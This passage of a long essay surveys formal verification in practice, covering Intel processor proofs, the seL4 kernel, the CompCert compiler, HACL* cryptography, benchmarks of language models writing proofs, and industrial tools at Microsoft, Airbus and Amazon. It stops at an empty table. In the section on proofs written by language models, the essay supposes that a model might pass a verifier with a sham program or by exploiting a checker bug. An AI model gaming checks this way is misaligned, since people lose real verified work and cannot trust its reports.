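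Finally, each processor inherits much of its design from the one before, so verifiers can reuse their work. One Pentium 4 proof about clearing cancelled operations took 12 person-quarters. Adapting it to the next two versions of the chip took 5 and then 1.5. The first saving came partly from a more powerful tool, which the team adopted because the old proof was impractical to transfer. Reuse better explains the second. More generally, Schubert reported that verifiers could build new proofs in less than half the original time by reusing parts of a database of some 14,000 specifications.

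### Outside the proofs

The execution cluster is one of four in a Core i7 core. The others fetch instructions, schedule them and handle memory, and the microcode is about as complex as a cluster. In *Formal Hardware Verification* (2015), Carl Seger of Intel said that the capacity of verification tools was growing more slowly than designs. He added that control logic was difficult to specify accurately, and that proofs divided along the structure of a circuit were very fragile when the circuit changed.

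Formal verification has since become possible in some of these areas. In *Microcode Verification*, Davis, Slobodova and Swords (2014) verified microcode routines for a processor that Centaur Technology was developing. They divided each routine into blocks, verified the blocks and combined the results, using specifications that Centaur had already used to verify the hardware. But microcode has little documentation, and programmers keep changing it after the hardware design is frozen, because it is the easiest place to fix bugs.

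A more serious limitation became public in January 2018, when researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities. Modern processors save time by starting work before determining whether a program needs it or is allowed to do it. If the work turns out to be unneeded or forbidden, the processor discards the results, but the work can still affect how long later operations take. An attacker can measure those times to infer secret data.

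Bar Kama and Kaivola explained that leaking a secret through timing is "not a problem" in the classic sense of functional correctness, because the secret never appears in a result. Intel's proofs that operations produced the right results remained true after Spectre and Meltdown, but nobody had specified what an attacker could learn from timing. The circuits mainly responsible for Meltdown were also outside the execution cluster, so even a broader specification for that cluster would not have prevented it.

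### Searching for leaks

After these discoveries, Bar Kama and Kaivola used symbolic simulation to look for a related weakness, in which one operation leaves data behind and another releases it.

Suppose a chip performs a 16-bit operation and then an 8-bit one. To save power, it stops the clock for the upper half of the circuit during the 8-bit operation. The upper half still holds data from the 16-bit operation, and this data may appear in the unused half of the new result. An ordinary proof would not detect the leak if the specification for the 8-bit operation ignored the unused half.

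In a symbolic simulation, every name records where and when its value entered the circuit, so Bar Kama and Kaivola checked whether each result contained only names from the operation's own inputs. Any other name, or an X, was suspicious. They could run this check without deciding what the unused bits should be.

They examined about 2,000 of the cluster's roughly 5,000 micro-operations, the ones that write to the main result lines. Of these, 10.6 percent had results that the specification left partly or wholly undefined. The check cleared most of them and left about 44 operations, 2.2 percent of those examined, as possible problems. Engineers then traced each suspicious value to see whether it could occur in a real chip. In about two months they found several previously unknown ways for data to leak, which Intel dealt with before finishing the product.

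This is strong evidence that the method finds previously unknown errors in a live design. It did not cover every route by which data can leave the cluster, and it cannot detect leaks in which an attacker infers secrets from timing alone.

### How routine it has become

Equivalence checking, the most widespread form of formal verification on chips, is less ambitious than Intel's work on the Core i7. It compares two descriptions of the same design, such as the designers' code and the circuit diagram made from it, and proves that they behave identically. It does not show that the original code was right. According to Seger, by 2015 Intel ran every design in full through such checks before manufacture, and any design engineer could use the tools.

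Intel also continued to verify its execution clusters. In 2015, Seger described proofs of more than 3,000 micro-operations as routine. By 2021 a typical cluster had more than 5,000, and Bar Kama and Kaivola called comprehensive verification standard practice on virtually all Intel Core projects of the previous two decades. *Efficient and exhaustive floating point verification using sequential equivalence checking* reports that ARM has also verified multiplication, division and square-root circuits, though ARM wrote the paper with Mentor, which sells verification tools.

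These accounts show that the method is routine for arithmetic at particular companies, but they don't establish that most chip designers use it for everything. Researchers were still trying to make it easier to use in August 2026, when *Forbench* (2026) proposed adding symbolic reasoning to the kind of test program that hardware engineers already write.

### Grading the sceptics on chips

The 1979 critics wrote about programs, so chip verification is a more direct test of their reasoning than of their exact claims. The comparison is still fair in one respect, because engineers describe a cluster in several hundred thousand lines of code before anyone builds it.

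| Prediction, applied to chips | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can verify a real system | Partly held | Intel verified a large component of a processor on sale, but not the whole processor |
| No verifier will manage without human help | Partly held | Equivalence checking is largely automatic, but people still write specifications and invariants |
| A verifier will never pass a real design | Failed | Intel completed the datapath and control proofs for the Core i7 cluster |
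| Large proofs will not be sums of small ones | Failed | Intel combined separate proofs for multiplication, division and control logic |
| A proof will not carry over to a changed design | Failed | Teams reran proofs every night and adapted them to later processors |
| Real specifications will be huge and unstable | Partly held | They were huge, but the behaviour that programmers rely on was stable |

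Practitioners also had doubts about capacity. Harrison (1999), in *Formal Verification of Floating-Point Arithmetic*, wrote that automatic methods "rapidly run into practical capacity limits" on many real systems, although chip makers already used them widely. That claim has held, since Seger was still reporting the problem in 2015. Engineers made progress by choosing suitable circuits and dividing the work.

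Fetzer's claim that no proof can guarantee that a physical machine will work correctly has also held up. Some early Intel 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed because their layout lacked enough electrical margin. A proof about the chip's logic would not have revealed this flaw. For this reason, Intel still tests its manufactured chips, including those whose arithmetic it has proved correct.

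## Has a whole working software system been proved correct, and at what cost?

When De Millo, Lipton and Perlis published their critique in 1979, a team at UCLA was trying to verify the kernel of a secure version of Unix. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. In five person-years the team finished 90 percent of the specification and 20 percent of the proofs about the code. The simplifications they made for the proofs slowed the kernel by about a factor of ten. A decade later a researcher completed a proof about a kernel, but the kernel was idealised and had only 320 lines of artificial assembly code.

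*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) recounts these attempts before describing the group's own kernel, seL4. The group, based in Sydney, completed a machine-checked proof of seL4 in July 2009. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, published the same year, describes CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly. The 1979 critics had counted both kinds of program among the hard cases.

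### A kernel in four descriptions

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only what requires full control of the hardware. It shares out memory and processor time and passes messages between programs. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, so the proof covers a complete kernel but nothing like a complete operating system.

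The team described the kernel at several levels of detail. This is roughly how each level treats the choice of which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor next:

| Level | How it chooses the next thread |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Pick any thread that is ready to run |
| Executable specification | Look through the queues of ready threads in a fixed order and take the first |
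| C code | Follow pointers through linked lists in memory |
| Machine code | Load and compare numbers at particular addresses |

Each level is a refinement of the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher level forbids. Taking the first thread in a queue is one way of picking any ready thread, so it is allowed. To prove refinement between two levels, the verifiers:

1. Define when a state of the lower level matches a state of the upper one. For example, the linked list in memory must contain exactly the threads in the queue.
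2. Show that the two levels match at the start.
3. Show that whenever the lower level takes a step from a matching state, the upper level could have taken a step that leaves them matching again.

Every run of the C code therefore corresponds to a run that the specification allows, no matter how long it lasts or what the programs running on the kernel do. The argument has the same form as the one for Hoare's division loop, with "the two states match" as the invariant.

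Most of the work went into proving other invariants. A linked list works only if its pointers are intact, and a write anywhere in the kernel could damage them, so the team had to show that every operation leaves every list valid. Proving such invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement proof, which linked the abstract specification to the executable one.

As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no request from a malicious program can make it depart from its specification.

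In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the handling of the processor's caches were correct, and they left out 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel up. The later proof about machine code removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct. According to the blog microkerneldude, it also removed the risk that the compiler's developers and the kernel's developers had understood C differently. Klein and colleagues found small mismatches of that kind, none of which led to wrong behaviour, and no real compiler bugs. The other assumptions remained in 2014.

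The team designed seL4 so that they could verify it. It runs on one processor core and, while it is working, checks for interrupts only at chosen points. Most requests have two phases. The first checks that the request is legitimate, without changing anything. The second carries it out and cannot fail, so the proof doesn't have to cover undoing a half-finished request.

Unlike UCLA's choices, these did not make the kernel slow. Sending a message took 227 processor cycles on the verified fast route, compared with 206 in a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code. The team's best unverified version took 188.

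### Security proofs on top

A correct kernel could still be insecure if its specification allowed something harmful. The team therefore proved further properties of the specification, including integrity, which means that a program cannot change data it has no authority to change. Because the C code had been proved to refine the specification, integrity also held for the code without extra work. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimated was a tenth of what a direct proof about the code would have needed.

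Confidentiality was harder to prove because refinement does not preserve it. Suppose a specification lets the kernel pick any ready thread. A kernel that picks thread A when a secret bit is 0 and thread B when it is 1 meets that specification, but reveals the secret to anyone who can observe the order. The team had to rewrite the specification to remove such choices and then update the old proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. Including the new proofs and a change to the scheduler, confidentiality took 40.7 person-months in total. The result does not cover leaks through the processor's caches, the kind of leak that Spectre and Meltdown later exploited in chips with verified arithmetic.

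### The bill for seL4

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Linking the C code to the machine code | 2 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |

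The figures for the original proof are rough estimates, while those for security come from weekly records. By these figures, proving the C code correct took about nine times as much work as writing it.

Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its original proof at $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high grade of security certification that has weaker requirements. They also estimated that, with the tools already built, a team repeating the work on a new kernel would need eight person-years, only twice what a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel. Their claim that verified software costs about double is based on this estimate, which is a projection by the people who built the tools. The actual project cost much more.

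They also reported that student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof revealed another 144. Many were simple slips, and some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one place, the code tested for an absent interrupt by checking for zero, although the hardware uses 255 to mean "none".

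This is much better evidence than the testimonials the 1979 critics complained about, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Nobody tested the same code thoroughly, and doing so might have found some of the 144.

### A compiler that cannot silently mistranslate

CompCert translates most of the C language into assembly code. Leroy proved that if a source program never does anything undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array, the compiled program matches it in whether it stops and what input and output it performs. The proof does not cover source programs that do something undefined.

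As Leroy himself pointed out, a compiler that answers every program with an error message would satisfy the theorem. The proof ensures that CompCert doesn't produce wrong code without warning, but only running it can show that it is useful.

The compiler works in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, and Leroy proved each pass correct separately. If every pass preserves a program's behaviour, then so does the whole compiler, which Leroy says is trivial to prove. His proof is therefore a big verification that is the sum of small ones, which the critics had seen no reason to think possible.

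One pass, register allocation, also illustrates a technique that matters later. A program may use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so the compiler tries to make variables share. Take this fragment, in which x arrives from elsewhere and is not needed again:

```
a := x + 1
b := a × 2
c := b + 3
return c
```

One register is enough for all four variables. With x = 4, it holds 4, then 5, then 10, then 13. After the second line, the register no longer holds the value of a, so a proof that required every variable to keep its value would fail. Leroy's invariant requires agreement only for variables that the program will still read. The program never reads a after that line, so losing its value has no effect.

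Finding a good assignment of variables to registers is difficult, and the method CompCert uses is awkward to prove correct. Leroy left it unproved and instead wrote a small checker, which he proved correct. The checker tests whether each proposed assignment puts two variables that are needed at the same time in the same register. If it finds such a mistake, the compiler stops.

Proving the CompCert compiler correct took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. By 2011, the proof had grown to 50,000 lines and four person-years (Leroy, *Verifying a compiler*, 2011). Programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12 percent slower than those compiled with GCC, the standard free compiler, at its second level of optimisation. Leroy thought the test suite was too small for firm conclusions.

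Leroy listed what users still had to trust: the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, the unverified parts at either end of the compiler, the tools that turn the Coq text into a running program, and Coq itself. He worried least about Coq and most about the two formal descriptions. If his description of C differs from what programmers mean by C, he has proved the compiler correct for a different language.

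### Six years of computer time against CompCert

A group at the University of Utah tested this with Csmith, a program that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. The method needs no specification because it compares the compilers' outputs with each other.

The group published its results in 2011. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), Lipton, one of the original critics, asked whether his 1979 paper had missed the point, and a reader answered by quoting the Csmith study. Csmith had found bugs in every compiler the group tried. In most of them, it found errors in the middle stages, where a compiler rearranges the program to make it faster. Those stages are verified in CompCert, and the errors were absent there. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler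 in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

Csmith had earlier found errors in CompCert too, but they were in places where Leroy had said errors could occur. Some were in the unverified front end. Others arose because the formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so CompCert generated instructions that the assembler rejected.

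This experiment is the strongest evidence for software verification from the period, because the people who ran it had not built CompCert and were trying to break it. However, CompCert performed fewer optimisations than GCC, which gave it fewer opportunities to go wrong, so the proof may not fully explain its reliability. Even so, the other compilers had far more users and years of testing, and Csmith found errors in them.

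### Cryptography in a web browser

seL4 and CompCert serve specialists. Verified cryptography reached the general public. In 2017 Jean-Karim Zinzindohoué, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and two colleagues published HACL*, a cryptographic library written in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and translated from there into C. Mozilla put its code for Curve25519, a standard method by which two computers agree on a secret key, into Firefox that year. By 2025 HACL* also supplied Python's built-in versions of the common hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data.

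Curve25519 requires arithmetic on numbers of up to 255 bits, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Such a number does not fit in one register of a 64-bit processor, so programmers commonly split it into five 51-bit pieces. After a multiplication, some pieces are too large, and the code must carry the excess into the next piece. It multiplies the excess from the top piece by 19 and adds it to the bottom piece, because dividing 2²⁵⁵ by 2²⁵⁵ − 19 leaves a remainder of 19.

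To make code faster, a programmer might leave out a carry that seems unnecessary. If the carry matters only when one piece is all ones, a random test will expose the mistake about once in two million billion tries. An attacker who understands the code can construct that case. A proof covers every case, including that one.

The HACL* team derived their specifications from the published standards for each method. They gave secret numbers a special type that prevents the program from branching on them or using them as memory addresses, which removes two common ways for secrets to leak through timing. The proofs don't show that the mathematical problem behind Curve25519 is hard to solve, and anyone who compiles the C code with GCC has to trust GCC.

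These routines suit verification for the same reasons chip arithmetic does. They are short, their specifications are public and rarely change, and a mistake is expensive.

### How much proof for each line of code

Real projects now provide figures to set beside the critics' imaginary package:

| Work | Code | Proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare's division program, 1969 | 5 lines | 12 lines | 2.4 |
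| The critics' imaginary package, 1979 | 300 lines | 20,000 lines | 67 |
| CompCert, 2009 | about 5,900 lines | about 32,000 lines | 5.4 |
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines | 200,000 lines | 23 |
| seL4, 2014 | about 10,000 lines | 480,000 lines, with specifications | about 48 |

For seL4 in 2009, the ratio is closer to 27 if we count only the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covered. It later rose because the team proved more about the same kernel, so a high ratio can reflect how much was proved as well as how hard it was to prove. CompCert's ratio is low partly because Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, where he could reason about it directly.

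The comparison with 1979 is inexact because the critics meant the output of an automatic verifier, while the lines in the table are mostly instructions that people wrote to guide a proof assistant, which fills in many smaller steps. Still, the critics' guess was within a factor of three of seL4's first figure, and Dijkstra's objection to their arithmetic now looks weak.

They were also right that such a proof would be very long and that few people would want to read it. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, calculated that the 2009 proof would fill 3,500 pages and make a stack half a metre high. But the forecast that nobody could verify a system for real use has failed, because it depended on the assumption that people have to read a proof before they can believe it.

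### What happens to a proof when the code changes

Klein and colleagues maintained the seL4 proofs as the kernel changed, and recorded how much work some of the changes took. Their figures test the 1979 claim that a proof will not carry over to a changed program.

| Change to seL4 | Effort to make it | Effort to re-verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
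| Interrupts, memory page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions for replying to messages | Not given; under 5 percent of the code | About 1 person-year |

The first two rows refute the prediction as the critics worded it. The change in the third row took more work to re-verify, but it was a large one that altered 12 percent of the Haskell prototype from which the team derived the executable specification and added another 37 percent. Re-verification took about a third as long as the team had already spent on proofs.

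The last row partly supports the critics, because a change to less than a twentieth of the code took 17 percent as much effort as the original proof. In seL4 a program needs a capability, an unforgeable token of permission, for nearly everything it does. The team added a new kind that the kernel creates when a message arrives and deletes as soon as the receiver has replied. Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under many conditions, and the kernel had previously done so only in a few carefully controlled places. Several old invariants turned out to be false once it did so during ordinary message passing, so the team had to change them and prove them again for the whole kernel.

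The effort of re-verification therefore depends mainly on how many invariants a change disturbs, and the number of altered lines predicts it poorly. The change in the fourth row fits the critics' image of a butterfly's wing wrecking a large system quite well, but they were wrong to suppose that every change would be like that.

The proofs have now lasted much longer than the two or three years critics thought a fanatic might spend on one program. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists extensions since 2009 to Intel processors, to ARM's support for virtual machines and to many new features. A server re-checks the proofs after every change and reports which parts fail. Developers no longer have to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

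The need for proof influences which changes get made. Developers discuss a change with the verification team before it enters the official kernel. The verified code for passing messages is slower than the best unverified version because small optimisations for particular processors aren't always worth the work of a new proof. Outsiders who want an unplanned feature verified have to provide funding, according to the seL4 project's website, which also calls predicting the cost of re-proof "a bit of a black art". *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes work on better estimates and on tools that generate code and its proof together.

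### Believing a proof that nobody reads

Nobody needs to check the half-metre stack because the team wrote it in Isabelle, a proof assistant that represents theorems as a special kind of data. Only the functions in Isabelle's trusted kernel can create such data, and each function corresponds to a rule of logic. Isabelle's elaborate search methods must call those functions to produce a theorem. Isabelle can also export a complete proof for a separate, simple program to check. Coq works a little differently, building each proof as an object that a small kernel then re-checks.

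Asperti and colleagues describe a traditional proof as both certifying that a statement is true and explaining why. A machine can take over the certification and leave the explanation to people. The 1979 critics had treated the two as inseparable, so a proof too dull to read seemed worthless to them.

Lipton still held to the older view in 2019, when he compared two results about packing spheres as densely as possible. Thomas Hales solved the three-dimensional case with so much computation that referees could not be fully sure it was correct, so he then produced a formal proof. Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional case with a short argument that other mathematicians understood within days and extended to 24 dimensions within a week. Lipton thought the purpose of a great proof was to let other mathematicians understand and build on it in this way.

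That is hard to dispute as an account of mathematics, but it matters less for a compiler, whose users want to know that it works and have no plans to extend the theorem. Program proofs also contain more ideas than the critics supposed. The seL4 team once cut a planned optimisation from about 20 lines to one because the kernel's invariants revealed something its programmers had not seen.

People read parts of these proofs. They need to read the specification and the statement of the theorem, because no machine can tell them whether these match what was intended. They also read one another's lemmas to reuse them. The seL4 team's proof about machine code relied on a formal model of the ARM processor that researchers in Cambridge had built. Other researchers built a logic for reasoning about programs on top of one of CompCert's intermediate languages. A community has therefore formed around verifications,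 which critics had predicted could not happen, though it consists mostly of specialists.

The large libraries that proof assistants now depend on, such as Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and Lean's mathlib, grew from many people's separate contributions, each reviewed by editors or maintainers, rather than from a central plan. In the 1990s, the QED manifesto had proposed that experts first agree on which mathematics to formalise and in what order, but the project stopped after two workshops. In 2009, Asperti and colleagues recommended something closer to Wikipedia, in which anybody can add to a shared collection with little central direction.

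### When the proof checker is wrong

Trusted kernels have had bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found, on average, about one critical bug a year in Coq, meaning a bug that could let someone prove a false statement. Coq's logic was sound, but an efficient implementation is complicated, and later changes can break conditions that its developers never wrote down. Sozeau's group responded by verifying a version of the checker in Coq itself.

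Isabelle had a similar problem. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described how a user could combine two kinds of definition, each harmless alone, into a circular definition and use it to prove a contradiction, and therefore anything. Isabelle's developers added a check for such circular definitions.

No one is known to have accepted a false theorem about seL4 or CompCert because of these bugs. To exploit one, a user normally has to write something peculiar that would not appear in an honest proof. Errors in the specification are a more common danger. Leroy ranked the language descriptions as his greatest worry and Coq as his least, and that still looks right, as long as whoever writes the proof is not trying to fool the checker.

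### Proofs written by language models

People wrote most of the proof lines counted above, and their time made up most of the cost. Language models can now write some of these lines. If a model writes a wrong proof, the proof checker rejects it, and the model can use the error message to try again. Leroy's register allocator works on the same principle, with a trusted checker testing what an untrusted part proposes.

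In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. They asked off-the-shelf language models to write a program for each one and prove that the program met it. An attempt counted as a success if the verification tool accepted the proof.

| Tool | Specifications | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82 percent |
| Verus, for the language Rust | 2,334 | 44 percent |
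| Lean | 7,141 | 27 percent |

The three sets contain different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the tools. Part of the gap arises because Dafny and Verus pass most of the logical work to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the proof itself. Using Dafny or Verus also requires more trust, because they have no small kernel that re-checks the solver's answers.

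Bursuc's group also reported results on an older task in Dafny, where the program is already written and the model adds only the hints the verifier needs, such as loop invariants. The success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Finding invariants was the part of Hoare's method that needed invention, and models had become good at it for small programs.

For VERINA, another benchmark from 2025, Zhe Ye and colleagues gave models 189 programming tasks in Lean and scored code, specifications and proofs separately. With one attempt at each, the best general-purpose model wrote correct code for 61.4 percent, an adequate specification for 51 percent and a successful proof for 3.6 percent. Success rates are changing so quickly that the proof figure is a poor guide to later models. Better proving would not solve the problem of wrong specifications, because a checker can reject a wrong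 proof but has nothing to compare a specification with.

Neither benchmark measures how much work it would now take to verify a system like seL4. Their tasks are mostly small and self-contained, while the laborious part of verifying seL4 was a set of interdependent invariants that every kernel operation had to preserve. A model that can prove a thousand separate functions correct may or may not be able to find such invariants, or repair them after a change like the single-use permissions.

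The specification matters more when proofs take less work to produce. A sham program can meet Hoare's specification for division without dividing anything. A person who wanted to divide would never write it, but a model searching for any program the verifier will accept might. The model might equally find a bug in the checker that honest users had never triggered. Asking the model to write the specification as well does not help, since a misunderstanding of the task could then appear in both the program and the specification. The 1979 warning about specifications that are not independent of the program applies at least as strongly when one model writes both.

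## How widely is verification used, and how does that compare with its advocates' forecasts?

Few programmers prove a program correct. The most widely used verification methods prove much less than the seL4 and CompCert proofs did. They run automatically, check for particular kinds of error, and require little or no proof work from developers.

### Checking how drivers use Windows

Device drivers let Windows control printers, network cards and other equipment. Companies other than Microsoft write most of them, and many run inside the kernel, so one faulty driver can crash the machine. Around 2000, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research began building SLAM, a model checker for driver code. It became the engine of Static Driver Verifier, which Microsoft has supplied to driver developers since 2006.

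The tool checks rules about how a driver may use Windows. One rule concerns locks, which stop two pieces of code from changing the same data at once. A driver must not acquire a lock it already holds, or release one it doesn't hold. This code obeys the rule, though it takes a moment to see why:

```
repeat
    acquire the lock
    old := count
    if a request is waiting then
        release the lock
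        count := count + 1
until count = old
release the lock
```

SLAM uses the same loop of abstraction and refinement as the traffic-light example:

1. It tracks only whether the driver holds the lock, and assumes that every test can go either way.
2. It finds a run that breaks the rule: the driver acquires the lock, skips the "if", goes back to the top and acquires the lock again.
3. It compares this run with the real code. Skipping the "if" leaves count equal to old, so the loop would have ended. The run is impossible.
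4. It starts tracking whether count equals old, and searches again. This time it finds no violation, so every run obeys the rule.

Ball, Vladimir Levin and Rajamani reported in 2011 that Microsoft ran the tool on its own drivers late in the development of Windows 7, after its other checks, and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft had no reliable figures for drivers from other companies. A printer driver that passes can still print the wrong page, because none of the tool's rules describes what a printer should print.

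### Ruling out arithmetic errors on Airbus aircraft

Patrick Cousot's group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris built Astrée, which checks programs for errors such as division by zero, numbers too large for their storage, and attempts to read past the end of an array. It uses abstract interpretation, which in its simplest form means calculating with ranges instead of single values.

Suppose a sensor reading x lies between 0 and 100, and a program sets y to x + 1 and then divides 1,000 by y. Then y lies between 1 and 101 and is never 0, so the division is safe for every reading.

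Ranges also lose information. If the program sets y to x − x + 1, then y is always 1. But a tool that tracks only the range of x calculates that x − x lies between −100 and 100, so y lies between −99 and 101. That range includes 0, so the tool raises a false alarm. Such a tool can report errors that don't exist, but if it is sound, it cannot miss a real error of the kind it checks for.

In a large program, false alarms can hide the real ones. Cousot's group therefore designed Astrée to track relations between variables and to recognise the digital filters common in flight-control code. In November 2003, Astrée analysed the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's main flight-control program in 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. It raised no alarms, which proved that the program had none of the errors it checks for. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380.

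The group had designed Astrée for this family of programs, which avoid features such as recursion that make analysis harder. The result also doesn't show that the aircraft responds correctly to its pilots.

### Designs and permissions at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services have used formal specification and model checking on difficult design problems since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015). They model a design in TLA+, Lamport's specification language, and use a model checker to search the model's possible runs for errors. By the time of the article, they had done this for ten large systems. In the database service DynamoDB, the checker found a bug that could lose data and that design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed. The shortest run that led to the bug had 35 steps.

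A TLA+ model describes a design, so the code can still differ from it. The team behind ShardStore, the program that stores data on the disks of Amazon's S3 service, checked the code directly. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* calls their approach lightweight formal methods. ShardStore must handle disks, caches and crashes, but a customer should see only a table of names and contents. The team wrote a simple program that behaves like such a table, ran long random sequences of operations on both programs, and compared the results. They reported that their methods kept 16 problems out of the live service. These random tests cannot prove the code correct, but engineers can rerun them whenever it changes.

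Brooker and Desai (2025) report in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* that AWS still uses TLA+ but has added P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of state machines. Its engineers also use property-based testing, which checks a stated property on many generated inputs, and fault-injection testing, which deliberately makes parts of a system fail. Brooker and Desai call the whole collection "formal and semi-formal methods" in the article's subtitle.

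The largest figure is for checking permissions, where Neha Rungta of AWS reported in 2022 that the company was making a billion solver queries a day. An AWS tool called Zelkova turns a customer's access rules into a formula and gives it to a solver similar to a SAT solver, but able to reason about text and numbers as well. Suppose a customer believes that only its staff can read a file, but its rules allow access from the office network and also to any username that begins with "test". The solver looks for a request that the rules allow and that doesn't come from staff, and finds an outsider with the username "test1". If it finds no such request, the customer has a proof that covers every possible request, and can benefit from it without ever seeing a formula.

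All these figures come from Amazon's own engineers, who were mostly describing projects that went well.

### How much software anyone verifies

Nobody has measured what share of the world's software has a full proof of correctness, but it is certainly far below 1 percent. seL4 and CompCert together had fewer than 15,000 lines of code in 2009. Hoare's *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) mentioned telephone systems with tens of millions of lines, each more than 600 times as large as both projects combined.

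In *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (2009), the best-known survey of industrial use, Jim Woodcock and three colleagues collected data on 62 projects. Of these, 92 percent reported better quality. About three times as many reported saving time as losing it, and about five times as many reported lower costs as higher ones, although many gave no answer on time or cost. These results are weak evidence about ordinary projects, because the respondents had chosen formal methods and were willing to discuss them. The survey also didn't measure how common the methods were.

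In 2020 Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol published a survey of 130 experts in formal methods. About 70 percent said that engineers' lack of training was holding back industrial use, which was the most common answer. The experts also criticised the tools, many of which come from universities and are not professionally maintained.

More recent judgements are similar. Jonathan Bowen, who has promoted formal methods since the 1980s, gave a talk in December 2025 whose slides describe them as "still little used in practice", except for safety and security (Bowen, *Formal Methods*). John Regehr, who knew what a proof could achieve because he belonged to the Utah group that tested CompCert, wrote in a blog post that correctness proofs had not become a mainstream way to improve software at all. He added in the post, which borrows the title of Hoare's paper, that lightweight methods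 were widely used, including tools that quickly find shallow errors.

The answer also depends on what counts as verification. In many programming languages, a programmer can declare that a variable holds a whole number, and the compiler rejects any program that might put text in it. Hoare called type-checking of this kind a triumph of theory. It is an automatic proof of a very weak specification, and millions of programmers rely on it without thinking of it as proof.

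### When a proof is worth its price

An organisation considering verification has to compare the cost of the proof with the cost of the errors it would prevent. Checking a few properties gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof, but it usually costs much less because a tool can automate most of the work. The benefit depends on the system. John D. Cook, in *Software quality* (2018), contrasts pacemaker software with a video game, and argues that code reviews and tests are the cheapest way to make most software good enough.

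Cook also considers a $300 million Mars probe that a bug destroyed. Spending an extra billion dollars on verification might have saved it, but the same money would pay for three more missions.

In the 1970s, some advocates named air-traffic control as software that people should verify whatever the expense. The British company Altran Praxis later built iFACTS, which predicts the paths of aircraft and warns controllers about conflicts, and it went into service in 2011. According to Bowen's slides, the developers wrote much of the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and about 150,000 lines of code in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada designed for proof. They proved that the code would not fail with a run-time error. They did not prove that it met its specification because, according to the slides, this was "not considered cost-effective".

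The reason may be cost. At seL4's cost of $362 a line, 150,000 lines would cost about $54 million, even if the cost of a proof grew only in proportion to the amount of code.

The iFACTS developers disagreed with the 2020 survey's experts about training. They taught 75 people to read Z in three-day courses, and concluded that training was easy and cheap. But writing Z was much harder than reading it. They had trained only 11 people to write it, who needed three months on the job to become fluent. They also called tools the Achilles heel of formal methods. Their own Z specification was a Microsoft Word document of about 1,000 pages, and merging versions of it was painful.

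De Millo, Lipton and Perlis demanded evidence that verification finds errors as well as ordinary testing does. A trial sponsored by the US Air Force came close to providing it. Steven Miller, Michael Whalen and Darren Cofer described the trial in a 2010 article, part of which Clifton reproduces in *State of the Practice of Formal Methods*. Two separate teams examined software from a Lockheed Martin drone, focusing on the logic that manages its backup equipment. The team using model checking found 12 errors, while the team using testing found none. The errors were intermittent, or occurred only after nearly simultaneous events or a long sequence of steps. Both teams agreed that model checking was the more cost-effective way to find errors.

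This was a single trial on one kind of program, with tools developed by the people who reported it. But Rockwell Collins also used the tools on a product, software that controls what appears on each cockpit display. The engineers checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions. By the end, the developers were rerunning the checks after every change without being told to.

Clifton's slides also summarise an article on Praxis, the former name of the company that built iFACTS. Praxis charged 50 percent more than its competitors and fixed any bugs for free. It reported less than one bug per 10,000 lines, supposedly 50 to 1,000 times better than average. Hoare estimated that professional software has one to ten errors per thousand lines, which would make Praxis's rate at least 10 to 100 times better. Even that smaller advantage might justify the higher price for a customer who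 expects bugs to be expensive.

### Grading the optimists

Advocates of verification also made forecasts, and the rule for grading the critics applies to them too.

| Forecast or claim | Deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|
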